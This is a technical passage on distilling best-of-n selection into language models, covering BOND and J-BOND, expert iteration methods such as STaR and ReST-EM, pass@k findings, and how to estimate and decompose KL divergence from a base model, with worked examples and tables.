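Sessa and colleagues tested the mixture on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The base model was a fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model, and the reward came from a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They set n = 8, estimated quantiles from 16 samples per prompt and compared w = 0, 0.5 and 1. During training they measured both divergences with 32 samples per prompt.

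Giving the two divergences equal weight lowered both, whereas training on either one alone left the other higher. The mixture also raised the average log quantile about as much as the pure policy gradient did, while fine-tuning on winners alone raised it less. Results for n = 4 and n = 16 were similar. Sessa and colleagues present these results as curves, and people did not judge the summaries. The test therefore supports the choice of loss but does not show how much better the summaries were.

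The BOND paper states its reward inconsistently, which matters for implementation. Its description of the practical reward uses the estimated quantile, but the derivation and a later passage use the quantile's logarithm. Training on the plain quantile with the same coefficient leads to a different target. For n = 8 and no ties, that target beats the base model in 85.8% of comparisons and has a KL divergence of 0.95 nats from it. Both figures are lower than for best-of-eight.

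Every method so far keeps its target fixed as the model improves. *Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, argues that a fixed target caps performance, and it re-estimates the best-of-n distribution during training. BOND can also move its target by using later versions of the model as the new base.

### Training a generator whose outputs will still face selection

Inference-aware fine-tuning, proposed in December 2024, still uses best-of-n sampling at inference time. It trains the generator to make the best of n draws as good as possible, which can require a very different generator from one that has to succeed in a single draw.

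Suppose a class of problems has two plausible solution methods. Method A solves 60% of the problems, method B solves the other 40%, and nothing in a problem indicates which one will work. An automatic checker identifies correct answers.

| Generator | One draw | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 60% | 60% |
| Uses A 60% of the time | 52% | 99.3% |
| Uses each method half the time | 50% | 99.6% |

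Training for one correct answer leads to the first generator. Suppose instead that the base model uses each method equally often and we fine-tune on its winning samples. The result is roughly the second generator, because the checker picks A on 60% of problems and B on 40%. Training for best-of-eight favors a generator close to the third, even though its single draws are the worst of the three.

The training signal also differs. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, best-of-n with a perfect checker succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)^n. A small increase in p raises this probability by n·(1−p)^(n−1) times as much. For n = 8, the multiplier is 5.6 when p is 5% and 0.06 when p is 50%. The training signal therefore comes mostly from problems the model rarely solves, with very little from those it solves half the time.

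Chaudhry's results show how far the two goals can diverge. GRPO raised the success rate of a single random attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98% of them and the GRPO models about 96%, a difference within the margin of error. A user who could run 64 attempts and had a checker would have seen no measurable benefit from the training.

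### Choosing a loss and recognizing failure

A developer can detect most failures by comparing the trained model's replies with real best-of-n winners for prompts outside the training set. These winners are a better baseline than ordinary base-model replies because, if the selector favors long replies, the winners will be longer too, and only the length the trained model adds beyond that is a side effect of training.

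The developer can also use the same winners to check whether training is raising their probability. In a perfect copy of best-of-eight without ties, a winner's log-probability is on average 1.2 nats higher than under the base model. If it falls instead, training has moved probability to other outputs, even if the win rate looks good. To check variety, the developer can draw several replies per prompt from the trained model and compare them with the winners of several separate batches. If the replies resemble one another more than those winners do, that is a sign that the model has settled on one kind of winning reply.

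| Method | What it needs | When it fits | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners | n draws per prompt, one kept | Plenty of data, simple training | Winners hardly gain probability; poor mixtures of good styles |
| Contrastive loss alone | Best and worst of n draws | Hard to recommend | Winners lose probability; replies grow longer |
| BoNBoN | Best and worst of n draws | A fixed dataset, no sampling during training | Good replies at low temperature only |
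| Variational best-of-n | Base-model samples for quantiles; sampling during training | Large n | Repeated draws look alike |
| BOND's mixture | Winners, quantiles and sampling during training | Both quality and variety matter | Replies less varied than the winners, or often worse |
| Inference-aware fine-tuning | Groups of n draws during training, and a selector at use | Selection will continue after training | Best-of-n no better than from the base model |

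## Repeating the round: expert iteration

A generator trained on best-of-n winners can be the starting point for another round of sampling, selecting and training. If every round copied its target perfectly, M rounds of best-of-n would produce the same generator as one round of best-of-n^M, with far fewer samples. In practice, the copying is imperfect, and researchers disagree about whether repeated rounds teach a model to do anything it could not already do.

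### A search that teaches a network

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this kind of loop expert iteration. They designed it for problems that require a sequence of decisions, such as board games. A tree search, the "expert", looks ahead through possible moves and finds good ones, but slowly. A neural network, the "apprentice", learns to predict what the search would choose, so it can suggest a similar move at once. The network then guides the next search toward promising moves, which makes the search stronger and gives the network better examples to learn from.

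For a language model, drawing n outputs and ranking them replaces the tree search, and fine-tuning on the winners replaces training the network to predict the search's moves. The next round draws from the improved model, just as the next search uses the improved network. Progress in each round depends on how much better the winners are than single draws and on how much of that advantage the model retains after training.

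Best-of-n is a weaker expert than tree search. It ranks finished outputs, so it can only return one of the n that the model sampled. A tree search can build a line of play step by step that the network alone would almost never produce.

### The composition rule

Without ties, the winner of n draws falls below the base model's reward quantile u with probability u^n. A perfect copy of best-of-n produces such an output with the same probability in a single draw. If we draw n outputs from the copy and keep the best, all n must fall below u for the winner to do so, which has probability (u^n)^n, or u^(n²). Every further round raises the exponent by another factor of n, so after M rounds

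best-of-n, repeated M times = best-of-n^M.

Sessa and colleagues use this rule to justify repeating BOND. The rule also holds when outputs repeat, because the same argument works with the exact quantile F(y) in place of u. In the bread example, three perfect rounds of best-of-two raise the share of plain explanations from 20% to 36%, then 59%, then 83%, which is the same share that best-of-eight gives.

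The rule holds only if the selector ranks outputs in the same order every time. It fails for a person who picks outputs with probability proportional to exp(reward), because repeated rounds then keep improving the generator well past the point where larger batches stop helping.

### Ten rounds of best-of-two

Ten perfect rounds of best-of-two give the same result as one round of best-of-1024. They take 20 draws per prompt instead of 1,024, so for 10,000 prompts the developer generates 200,000 outputs rather than about ten million, but has to train the model ten times.

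| Rounds | Equals best-of- | Draws per prompt | KL from previous generator, nats | KL from base model, nats | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.19 | 1.20 | 88.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 0.19 | 2.50 | 97.0% |
| 10 | 1024 | 20 | 0.19 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

Each generator is 0.19 nats from the one before it, and ten steps add up to 1.93 nats. But the final generator is 5.93 nats from the base model, about three times that sum.

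The two figures differ because a KL divergence averages over the outputs of the newer generator. After the first round, many outputs come from the lower half of the ranking, where selection reduced the probabilities. Their negative log-ratios offset much of the gain at the top, so the average is 0.19 nats. Almost all of the tenth generator's outputs come from the top 1% of the base model's ranking, and the first round had nearly doubled the probability of each of those outputs. Averaged over the tenth generator's outputs, the log-ratio is 0.69 nats (close to ln 2) for the first round, 0.57 for the eighth and 0.19 for the tenth. Over all ten rounds, these averages add up to 5.93.

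Many small steps can therefore take the model far from the base model. A developer who resets the reference model after every round and checks that the divergence stays below 0.2 nats will see nothing unusual in any of the ten rounds. A KL penalty toward the previous generator likewise limits how fast the model moves but not how far it eventually goes. Only the selection itself limits the total. One round of best-of-two can at most double the probability of any output, so ten rounds can move the model at most 10·ln 2, or 6.93 nats.

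### When the selector can only pass or fail

An automatic checker that marks answers right or wrong sets a different limit. Suppose the base model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the developer runs perfect rounds of best-of-four, picking an output at random when all four are right or all four are wrong.

| Rounds | Equals best-of- | Success rate | KL from previous generator, nats | KL from base model, nats | Tie-free formula, nats |
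|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 34% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 81% | 0.47 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 99.9% | 0.20 | 2.29 | 3.17 |

The divergence from the base model cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A model reaches this limit if it always succeeds and keeps the original mix of correct solutions. The divergence is close to the limit after the third round, and a fourth round would change almost nothing, although the value given by the tie-free formula would keep rising by about 1.39 nats per round.

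The first round looks disappointing because 66% of the outputs it keeps are wrong. Developers usually discard wrong outputs and train only on correct ones. In the ideal case, further rounds are then pointless, because a model that perfectly learned the distribution of correct outputs would never fail, so filtering its samples again would remove nothing.

Repeated filtering can still help with problems that the model has not yet solved. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a batch of 32 attempts contains a correct solution only 28% of the time. When it doesn't, the problem adds nothing to the training data. Training on other problems may teach the model a method that also works on this one. If that raises the success rate to 5%, the next batch of 32 contains a correct solution 81% of the time.

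### STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to written reasoning in *STaR*. They gave a few worked examples to GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to produce the next training set.

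The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new training questions, since failed questions provided no training signal. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They added this reasoning to the training data without the hint, a step they call "rationalization". This step goes beyond selection because best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, whereas the hint can produce reasoning that the model would almost never have written unaided.

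On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J answered 36.6% correctly when it only saw worked examples. It reached 68.8% with the basic loop and 72.5% with hints, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. Hints made little difference on grade-school math problems, raising accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%. On addition, the model usually mastered sums of one length before the next with the basic loop, while hints let it learn several lengths at once.

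Checking only the final answer keeps some samples with bad reasoning, since even a random guess among five choices is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at higher temperatures instead of giving hints, but this produced more samples that reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues used much more sampling in a method called ReST-EM. In each round, they drew 32 solutions to every problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, or 64 to every programming problem in APPS. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and then fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 from its pretrained state. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a better distribution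 and fitting a model to it. Singh and colleagues describe expert iteration as another case of this method.

Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily from round to round, but on new MATH problems most of the gain came in the first round. On APPS, which has about a third as many training problems, accuracy on new problems fell in the second round, probably because of overfitting.

Repeating the round still helped more than sampling more solutions in the first one. On MATH, one round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, while the ordinary procedure reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. The differences are small, and Singh and colleagues did not rerun the experiments to measure chance variation.

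Restarting from the pretrained model preserves the effects of earlier selection, because the new training data come from the latest generator, but it discards side effects that had built up in the weights. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the previous round's model. The two approaches gave similar results on APPS, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data.

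### A moving target: iterative BOND and J-BOND

Sessa and colleagues repeat best-of-n distillation with a reward model as the selector. Their method, iterative BOND, trains the generator toward the best-of-n distribution of an anchor, a copy of the generator that starts out as the base model. After a set number of training steps, the current generator becomes the new anchor. The developer can keep n at 2 or 4 and avoid estimating the extreme quantiles that a large n requires.

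The experiment used the same news-summary task as the single-round method and moved the anchor every 1,000 steps. Single-round training with n = 4, 8 or 16 eventually stopped improving, and sooner for smaller n. The iterated versions kept gaining reward throughout, faster with n = 4 than with n = 2. At equal divergence from the base model, both approaches reached about the same average log quantile. This agrees with the composition rule, under which repeating the round produces the same series of generators as increasing n.

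J-BOND, the version for larger models, samples only three outputs per prompt at each step, one from the generator and two from the anchor. It fine-tunes the generator on the better of the two anchor outputs. It also gives the generator's own output a score of −ln 16 if it is worse than both anchor outputs and 0 otherwise, and uses that score in a policy-gradient update.

Using the number 16 makes this crude score correct on average for a median output. Such an output is worse than both anchor outputs a quarter of the time, so its average score is −(ln 16)/4 = −ln 2, the logarithm of its quantile. At any other quantile u, the average is −(1−u)²·ln 16, which matches ln u less well. The mismatch matters little when n is 2. If the policy-gradient part alone reached its optimum with no ties, the generator would beat the anchor 67.6% of the time at a divergence of 0.21 nats, compared with 66.7%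 and 0.19 nats for true best-of-two.

J-BOND moves the anchor slightly at every step by averaging its weights with the generator's, with a fraction η coming from the generator. In an experiment on the seven-billion-parameter Gemma, η = 0.02 produced the same gain in reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, but kept the generator closer to the base model. On the two-billion-parameter version, a larger η made the reward rise faster. An extra KL penalty toward the anchor slowed the movement and gave more reward for a given divergence.

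Sessa and colleagues also compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, at four strengths of KL regularization. J-BOND achieved more reward at a given divergence than REINFORCE did at any of the four. Its divergence from the base model grew at a steady rate, roughly as the composition rule predicts for an anchor moving at a constant pace, since each doubling of n eventually adds about 0.69 nats. These comparisons rely on reward-model scores. Google used J-BOND for several released models, including Gemma 1.1, but those models' good results against competitors do not show how much the algorithm contributed.

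### What goes wrong over many rounds

Training rarely captures the whole effect of selection. Suppose that after each round of best-of-two, half of the generator's outputs follow the winners' distribution and the other half follow the old one. Each round then multiplies the probability of the top-ranked outputs by 1.5 instead of 2. After ten rounds they are 58 times as likely as under the base model, compared with 1,024 times in the ideal case. If training is perfect but the person picks the better of two outputs only three times out of four, the result is the same.

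Training can also add traits that nobody selected for. If one round accidentally makes replies longer, the next round's candidates will also be longer, and the selector may have no short ones to choose from. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training also often worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

Each round trains on a finite number of winners, so the proportions among equally ranked outputs can shift by chance, though a perfect round would preserve them. If one kind of good reply makes up 1% of winners on average, a sample of 100 winners will contain none of it 37% of the time. If the generator stops producing that kind of reply, later rounds cannot select it.

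Selection also becomes less effective as outputs become more alike. Once the success rate reaches 81% in the pass/fail example, all four outputs pass in 44% of batches, leaving the checker nothing to choose between. Graded scores also get closer together. If the base model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two of its outputs differ by 0.33 on average. After five perfect rounds of best-of-two, the average difference is 0.03, which a human judge could easily miss.

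An imperfect reward model may keep distinguishing between outputs, but by its scoring errors rather than by their quality. With the earlier reward model, one base-model output in 1,000 is flawed but gets a top score. After five perfect rounds of best-of-two, 3% of the generator's outputs are flawed, and its true win rate against the base model is 94%. After ten rounds, 64% are flawed and the true win rate is 36%. Yet in every round, the win rate against the previous generator, as measured by the reward model, is 66.7%, and the divergence from that generator is 0.19 nats.

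Human judges would discover the problem late if they compared each generator only with its predecessor. In this example, every new generator up to the eighth beats the one before it by honest human judgment, but the true win rate against the base model starts to fall in the sixth round and is down to 77% by the eighth. Both comparisons are correct because each new generator usually gives a slightly better reply than its predecessor but occasionally a terrible one, and terrible replies become more common with each round. Developers who repeat the round should therefore keep comparing new generators with the original base model.

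### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Even perfect selection cannot make a model produce text that the base model gives zero probability. This limit rarely matters in practice, because language models give some tiny probability to almost any text. Researchers instead estimate what a model can produce in practice with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

The composition rule implies that a perfect copy of best-of-16 succeeds within k attempts exactly as often as the base model does within 16k attempts. Its pass@k should therefore be at least as high as the base model's for every k, though the gap can close at large k, once both models solve nearly everything they can.

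In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

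Given enough attempts, a model can reach a correct final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. Of 25 grade-school problems that the models rarely solved, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24, and the trained model to 23. The same crossover appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

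Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes the base model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. The evidence that the base model already had these solutions is uneven. On a set of competition problems, the base model solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved. They also showed that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but that test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

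The crossover shows that training lowered the model's success rate on some problems, which perfect selection would not do. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero. One likely reason is that the model uses the same weights for every problem, so reinforcing a method that works on many problems can suppress another that a few need. Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Adding a weak KL penalty for moving away from the base model did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve. It left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

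These experiments used reinforcement learning, and filtered fine-tuning may behave differently. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised pass@K at every K they tested. They ran only a few rounds, restarted from the pretrained model each time and limited the number of solutions per problem, all of which could help preserve variety. But the improvement was usually largest at K = 1, so the pretrained model might still score higher at a larger K.

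*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of how a model can improve without gaining information. It studies "sharpening", in which the model itself serves as the selector. In the simplest version, a form of best-of-n distillation, the developer draws N outputs, keeps the one to which the base model gives the highest probability, and fine-tunes on it. This can help because a model can easily calculate the probability of a finished answer, but finding the most probable answer may require an enormous search, and fine-tuning stores the result of that search in the model's weights. In tests with N = 50, selecting by the model's own probability often gave better accuracy than always choosing the most likely next token, and fine-tuning kept some of the benefit.

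Their theorems support only part of the claim that a base model limits what training can achieve. Fine-tuning on selected samples works well when the base model assigns enough probability to good outputs, a condition called coverage. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual outputs can succeed without coverage, so the limit depends partly on how outputs are explored during training.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to the finding that base models overtake their trained versions at large k. Its method uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, so training of this general kind need not narrow a model's range. The result does not show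 that selection alone can widen that range, because the teacher supplies outside information, much as the hints in STaR did. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k.

Even a higher pass@256 would not prove that a model had learned something new. Suppose a base model solves a problem on average once in 2,000 attempts. It has a 12% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so the problem will usually look unsolvable in a test at k = 256. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-two would raise the success rate to 40% on the first attempt and to practically 100% within 256. The solution was already in the base model's distribution, but a few hundred attempts would probably not have revealed it.

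## Measuring how much selection a trained generator has absorbed

Two measurements of a trained generator's outputs show how much selection it has absorbed. The first is the KL divergence, calculated from the probabilities that the trained and base models give each output. The second is where each output would rank among base-model outputs by the selector's score. The KL divergence is the sum of a part due to the change in ranking and a part that the selector's ranking does not explain.

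### Estimating the distance from the base model

The developer draws outputs y from the trained model π, adds up the log-ratios of their tokens, and averages the sums:

KL(π ‖ base) ≈ average of Σ_t [ ln π(y_t | earlier text) − ln base(y_t | earlier text) ].

The "earlier text" is the prompt plus the tokens before y_t, and the end-of-output marker counts as a token. The developer does this for each prompt and averages the results. Many outputs have a negative log-ratio, so a small sample can give a negative estimate.

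The number of outputs needed to estimate the KL divergence depends on how much the log-ratios vary. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that when two models are close, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the log-ratio. The standard error from N outputs is then about √(2·KL/N). Getting the standard error down to 10% of the true KL divergence takes about 400 outputs if the divergence is 0.5 nats and 40,000 if it is 0.005 nats.

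For a perfect copy of best-of-n without ties, the log-ratios have a standard deviation of (n−1)/n nats, and none exceeds ln n. With best-of-four, the mean log-ratio of 400 outputs has a standard error of 0.04 nats. An output with a log-ratio well above ln 4 (1.39) has gained more probability than best-of-four could give it.

Many training libraries use KL estimators from a short note, *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020). The note compares the plain log-ratio, k1, with two alternatives on pairs of normal distributions. In the table, r is base(y)/π(y), and bias and standard deviation are divided by the true divergence.

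| Estimator | Value for one sample | Bias, standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias, standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln r | 0, 20 | 0, 2 |
| k2 | (ln r)²/2 | 0.002, 1.42 | 0.25, 1.73 |
| k3 | r − 1 − ln r | 0, 1.42 | 0, 1.7 |

k3 can fail badly on whole outputs of a language model, even though it is unbiased, never negative and much less noisy than k1 at small distances. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and measured its distance from the starting model on 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

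The cause is the ratio r, which becomes enormous when the trained model produces an output that is now rare for it but common for the base model, such as a negative review. A perfect copy of best-of-n has the same problem, because selection makes the lowest-ranked outputs so rare that, without ties, the variance of r is infinite for every n of at least 2. The bias of k2 also grows quickly with the KL. If the log-ratios follow a normal distribution, k2 averages KL + KL²/2, or about 128 nats when the true KL is 15.

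Training code usually applies k3 to each token and adds up the results. The sum is also unbiased, and it is usually safer because the ratio for one token is rarely as extreme as the ratio for a whole output.

### A lower-variance estimator and its correction

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains that the KL divergence between two language models equals the expected sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions. Amini and colleagues use this to replace each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact divergence over all possible next tokens, a technique called Rao–Blackwellization. The resulting estimates are unbiased and never negative, and in the film-review test their standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11.

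They also claimed that its variance could never exceed that of k1. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, showed that this is false in general. In a comparison on 4,096 prompts, k1 had the lower variance on 1.5% of them. The share was 12.3% for Tülu 3, one of the three model families tested.

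For example, suppose the base model writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, and a checker rejects only AB. A generator that has absorbed the checker perfectly produces AA, BA and BB one third of the time each. Every output has a log-ratio of ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats, so k1 is exact after one sample. The token-by-token estimate is 0.75 nats when the first letter is A and 0.06 when it is B, so it is correct only on average.

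The method still helps in most cases, especially when the models are close. For outputs of up to 256 tokens, Re and colleagues found that it reduced the variance to 86% of k1's for GPT-2, 77% for Tülu 3 and 32% for Gemma 2. For consecutive Gemma 2 checkpoints, the variance fell to 6% to 11% of k1's. Where the method increased the variance, a weighted combination of the two estimates usually brought it slightly below k1's.

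Calculating the KL divergence exactly requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reduces this burden by calculating the divergence exactly for the k most likely tokens and estimating the rest from the sampled token.

An estimator can measure the divergence correctly and still give the wrong gradient when used as a training penalty. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled outputs as fixed, even though changing the model changes which outputs it produces. Tang and Munos show that differentiating k1 gives a gradient of zero on average, while differentiating k3 for a single choice gives the gradient of KL(base ‖ π) instead of the intended KL(π ‖ base). Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found that training on mathematics problems was stable when k1 was part of the reward but could become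 unstable when it was part of the loss. The penalty coefficient is therefore a poor guide to the final divergence, which the developer has to measure on the finished model.

### Settings that change the result

Sampling temperature can produce a large divergence without any training. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens at every step, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 94% and 6%. The two distributions differ by 0.081 nats per token, or 16 nats over 200 tokens. The developer should therefore use the same temperature for both models and calculate the log-probabilities at that temperature. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only if the tokens come from the distribution used to score them.

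If a rule that excludes unlikely tokens removes a token from the base model's distribution but the trained model can still produce it, the trained model's KL divergence from the base model is infinite.

To interpret a KL figure, a reader needs to know the reference model, the temperature and the maximum response length. The maximum length matters because each further token can only add to the expected divergence. Shah and colleagues state all three for their training runs (the initial model, 1.0 and 1,024 tokens).

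Some papers report the KL divergence as an average per token instead of a sum per reply. *KDRL* (2025), which trains a model partly by imitating a teacher, divides its estimate by the total number of tokens. For replies of 200 tokens, best-of-four's 0.64 nats would become 0.0032 nats per token. Multiplying by the average reply length recovers the sum if the developer averaged over all tokens at once, but not if they averaged within each reply first.

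The prompts and the base checkpoint must also stay fixed. A model trained on mathematics may be far from its base on mathematics prompts but close to it on requests for recipes. *EMA Policy Gradient* measures divergence from an anchor that follows the model during training rather than from the starting checkpoint. If the result is surprisingly large, the developer should check these settings first. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* notes that a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

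### Measuring selection by rank

To measure selection directly, the developer draws M outputs from the base model for each prompt, scores them, and ranks each trained-model output among them by score. A trained-model output's estimated reward quantile is the share of base-model outputs that score lower, plus half the share that tie. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average of these quantiles is the trained model's win rate against the base model, whatever the training method.

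The win rate gives an equivalent n. Best-of-n without ties wins n/(n+1) of comparisons, so a win rate w corresponds to

n = w/(1−w).

A win rate of 75% gives n = 3, and 80% gives n = 4. The estimate of n becomes imprecise as the win rate approaches 100%. With 400 independent comparisons, a measured 80% is compatible with any n from about 3 to 5, and a measured 98% with any n from about 28 to 170.

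Comparing trained outputs with real best-of-n winners from the base model works better at high win rates. A perfect copy of best-of-m beats the winner of n base-model draws with probability m/(m+n). A generator that beats best-of-64 winners half the time therefore has an equivalent n of 64, and its win rate is still far from the 100% limit.

Mistakes by the judge make the equivalent n too low. If people pick the better output only three times out of four, a perfect copy of best-of-four wins 65% of comparisons, which gives an equivalent n of 1.9. The same people could reveal this problem by comparing real best-of-four winners with base-model outputs, because those winners would also win 65% of the time. The formula also fails when many outputs tie. In the earlier coin example, a perfect copy of best-of-1000 wins 75% of comparisons, which gives an equivalent n of only 3.

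Generators with the same win rate can have very different quantile distributions. All three generators in this table beat the base model 80% of the time. The first copies best-of-four, and the second draws only from the top 40% of the ranking. The third draws 61% of its outputs from the top 1% and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining ranks.

| Generator | Outputs in bottom half | Outputs in top tenth | KL of the quantile distribution, nats |
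|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four | 6% | 34% | 0.64 |
| Top 40% only | 0% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Mostly top 1% | 20% | 65% | 2.14 |

The last column compares each generator's quantiles with the base model's, which are uniform. The third generator has learned strong selection but applies it only sometimes. A developer who saw only the win rate would mistake it for a generator that consistently imitates best-of-four.

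A histogram with ten equal bins is enough to estimate the quantile divergence for small n. For best-of-four, it gives 0.63 nats, compared with the true value of 0.64. A ten-bin estimate cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so larger n requires narrower bins near the top and enough base-model outputs to distinguish the top ranks.

### Derivation: splitting the divergence by rank

The following derivation applies the chain rule for KL divergence to one prompt. Let u be the reward quantile of an output y. Each model's probability for y is the probability of quantile u times the probability of y among outputs at that quantile:

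π(y) = π(u) · π(y | u) and base(y) = base(u) · base(y | u).

Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

ln[π(y)/base(y)] = ln[π(u)/base(u)] + ln[π(y | u)/base(y | u)].

Averaging over the trained model's outputs gives the decomposition:

KL(π ‖ base) = KL(π_u ‖ base_u) + E_u[ KL(π(y | u) ‖ base(y | u)) ].

The first term is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of the quantile u, π_u and base_u. The second is the average divergence between the two models' distributions over outputs of equal quantile, weighted by how often the trained model reaches each quantile. Neither term can be negative.

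Ideal best-of-n multiplies an output's base probability by a factor that depends only on the output's quantile. Outputs at the same quantile therefore keep the same probabilities relative to each other, so the second term is zero. Mroueh's proof of the upper bound for best-of-n relies on the same property.

Any other generator with the same quantile distribution has the same first term and a second term of at least zero. Best-of-n therefore has the lowest possible divergence for its quantile distribution. A second term of zero shows that training changed only the quantile distribution. It does not identify the method, because exponential tilting on the selector's scores also gives a second term of zero.

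In the bread example, suppose the plain explanation has two wordings, which the base model uses equally often and the selector ranks equally. A generator gives the three kinds of reply in the same proportions as best-of-eight but uses only one of the wordings. Its win rate is still 86%, but its KL divergence from the base model is now 1.65 nats. The quantile distribution contributes 1.07 nats, as before, and the lost wording adds 0.83 · ln 2, or 0.58 nats.

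Opening phrases can have an even larger effect. If one base-model reply in 1,000 begins with "Certainly!" and every trained reply does, that habit alone makes the divergence at least ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the phrase doesn't affect which replies are selected, its contribution falls entirely in the second term.

With many prompts, the developer has to calculate the first term for each prompt before averaging. Suppose a generator copies best-of-16 perfectly on half the prompts and is unchanged on the rest. Its average divergence is 0.92 nats, all of it due to the selector's ranking. If the developer pooled the quantiles from all prompts into one histogram, the first term would be only about 0.50 nats, and the developer would mistake the other 0.42 for a change among outputs of equal quantile. Calculating the term separately for each prompt requires a few hundred outputs per prompt from each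 model, for at least a small set of prompts, because random unevenness in the histograms from much smaller samples would noticeably inflate it.

Plotting log-ratio against quantile u is a further check. For a perfect copy of best-of-n, every point lies on the curve ln n + (n−1)·ln u. If outputs at nearly the same quantile have very different log-ratios, training has changed something that the selector's scores do not capture.

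### A generator with an 80% win rate and a divergence of 15 nats

Suppose a trained generator beats its base model 80% of the time, and its quantile histogram matches best-of-four on every prompt. Its equivalent n by win rate is 4. Beirami and colleagues express the tie-free divergence of best-of-n in terms of the win rate w:

ln[w/(1−w)] + 1/w − 2.

For w = 0.8, this gives 0.64 nats, the divergence that much selection ideally requires. One conjecture is that best-of-n never achieves the same win rate at a lower divergence, even when outputs repeat.

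If the measured KL divergence is 15 nats, solving ln n − (n−1)/n = 15 gives n of about 9 million. A generator that had absorbed that much selection would lose to the base model about once in 9 million comparisons, but this one loses once in five.

The chain rule splits the 15 nats into 0.64 from the quantile distribution and 14.4 from differences among outputs that this selector ranks equally. More than 95% of the divergence therefore does not reflect this selector's ranking.

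The 14.4 nats may be damage, but they may also come from a fixed opening phrase, a narrower range of wordings or new factual knowledge. They could also come from earlier training with another selector, in which case the generator has absorbed selection that this selector's scores do not measure. Scoring the same outputs with the other selector would show how much of the divergence its ranking explains. The two results may overlap, so the developer cannot simply add them.

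### Why the comparison has to use the base model

If there are no ties, the best of n outputs from a model beats another output from the same model with probability n/(n+1), because all n+1 outputs come from the same distribution. With four outputs, the best one wins 80% of the time. This win rate is the same before training and after any number of rounds, so it can't measure how much selection the model has absorbed.

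Only ties change the result. A generator that always gives the same reply scores 50%, so a drop toward 50% means the selector can no longer tell the outputs apart, either because selection was strong or because the model has become repetitive.

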